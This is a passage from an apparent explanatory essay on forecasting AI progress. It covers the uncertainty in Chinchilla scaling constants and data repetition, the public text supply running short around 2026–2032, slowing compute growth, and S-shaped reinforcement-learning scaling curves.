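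A forecast that knows only that compute rose a hundredfold cannot tell these cases apart. Nor is the near-tie between parameters and data secure. Under the original rounded constants, data alone would reach 1.818, almost as good as the 1.814 from growing both, and parameters alone would reach only 1.871. (Losses from the two sets of constants are not comparable with each other, because the irreducible loss differs.)

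If only old text is available, the best choice depends on which account of repetition is right. If repeats merely lose value, ten passes do almost no harm and the balanced plan is still best. Under the overfitting penalty, repeating the data makes the model worse than Chinchilla, and the best choice is to put everything into parameters. Strong weight decay would improve the balanced model to about 1.918, which is still no better than increasing parameters alone. The penalty probably overstates the harm here, since Lovelace and colleagues measured it on datasets over a thousand times smaller, and repetition seems to do less harm with larger datasets. Even so, a forecast that treats every processed token as new could be badly wrong.

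The formula is another source of error. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), general-purpose regression methods predict the Chinchilla runs better than the Chinchilla law, but imply nearly the same split. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main results hold under three different ways of counting parameters. The predicted split is therefore more reliable than the predicted losses. The choice of runs matters a great deal for distant predictions. When *Skaling* fitted both laws to an L-shaped selection of the Farseer runs instead of the full set, the Chinchilla law had about six times the error of the linked law on the most distant runs.

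### Compute is growing faster than text

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth were split evenly between parameters and data, each would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year.

The supply of text cannot sustain that for long. The latest estimate, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* (2024), put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for some repetition. Epoch AI expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. A balanced training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use all of it, and training runs were projected to reach that size in 2028. If developers train smaller models on five times more text than the best split requires, the date moves to 2027.

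That run is 100 times as large as Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and is the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI. The hundredfold increase in the example is therefore roughly how much training compute can still grow before text runs short. At fivefold growth a year, that takes just under three years.

The shortage could come sooner if models are sparse, as many recent ones are, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits to scaling, cites measurements in which a model that uses one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a model that uses all of them. The essay estimates that such a sparse model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations would need 400 trillion tokens. For comparison, the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout reported datasets of 36 and 40 trillion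 tokens. At 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the estimate rises to 1,400 trillion tokens, equivalent to 14 passes over 100 trillion, which according to the essay probably would not work well.

When the amount of text is fixed, developers can still enlarge the model. Epoch AI calculated that this could bring the same improvement as up to about 100 times more compute before progress levelled off. With the corrected constants, the limit is about 56 times, which only an infinitely large model would reach. Epoch AI expects synthetic text, other kinds of data and more efficient learning to drive progress after that, but a law whose only data term counts fresh tokens doesn't account for any of these.

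Compute growth may slow as well. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the total for a while if they take a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this cannot last, and that their growth would then depend on chip production. At 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes five years. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, longer training times have supplied about a third of compute growth since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend reaches that length around 2027.

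### Reinforcement learning and inference follow other curves

Developers have moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to reinforcement learning, on the grounds that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, o1 and o3 probably used different pretrained models, so this attribution is uncertain.

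The three pretraining curves do not predict what this spending buys. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's pass rate on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve in compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose the pass rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 processor-hours. The model reaches 45% at 10,000 hours and 57% at 100,000, but another tenfold increase in compute adds only two points.

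The ceiling depends on details that counts of parameters, tokens and steps don't capture. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Data also means something different here, because the model writes its own training answers and can attempt the same problems many times. Khatri and colleagues could still forecast results within a single training recipe, where a curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

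Such forecasts are less reliable outside the training domain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were nearly indistinguishable over those steps. When training continued to step 350, one run stayed closer to the line and the other levelled off, and predictions for coding and planning were much less reliable than those for mathematics. Forecasters therefore cannot infer from a good fit to the early part of a run whether performance is near a ceiling.

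In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretraining loss predicted performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These results suggest that a single scaling law could cover both stages, but it would need a separate term for reinforcement learning, because adding that compute to C in the Chinchilla formula would give the wrong answer.

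Forecasters who tracked only pretraining would have missed a speed-up in capabilities. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and this is not included in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.
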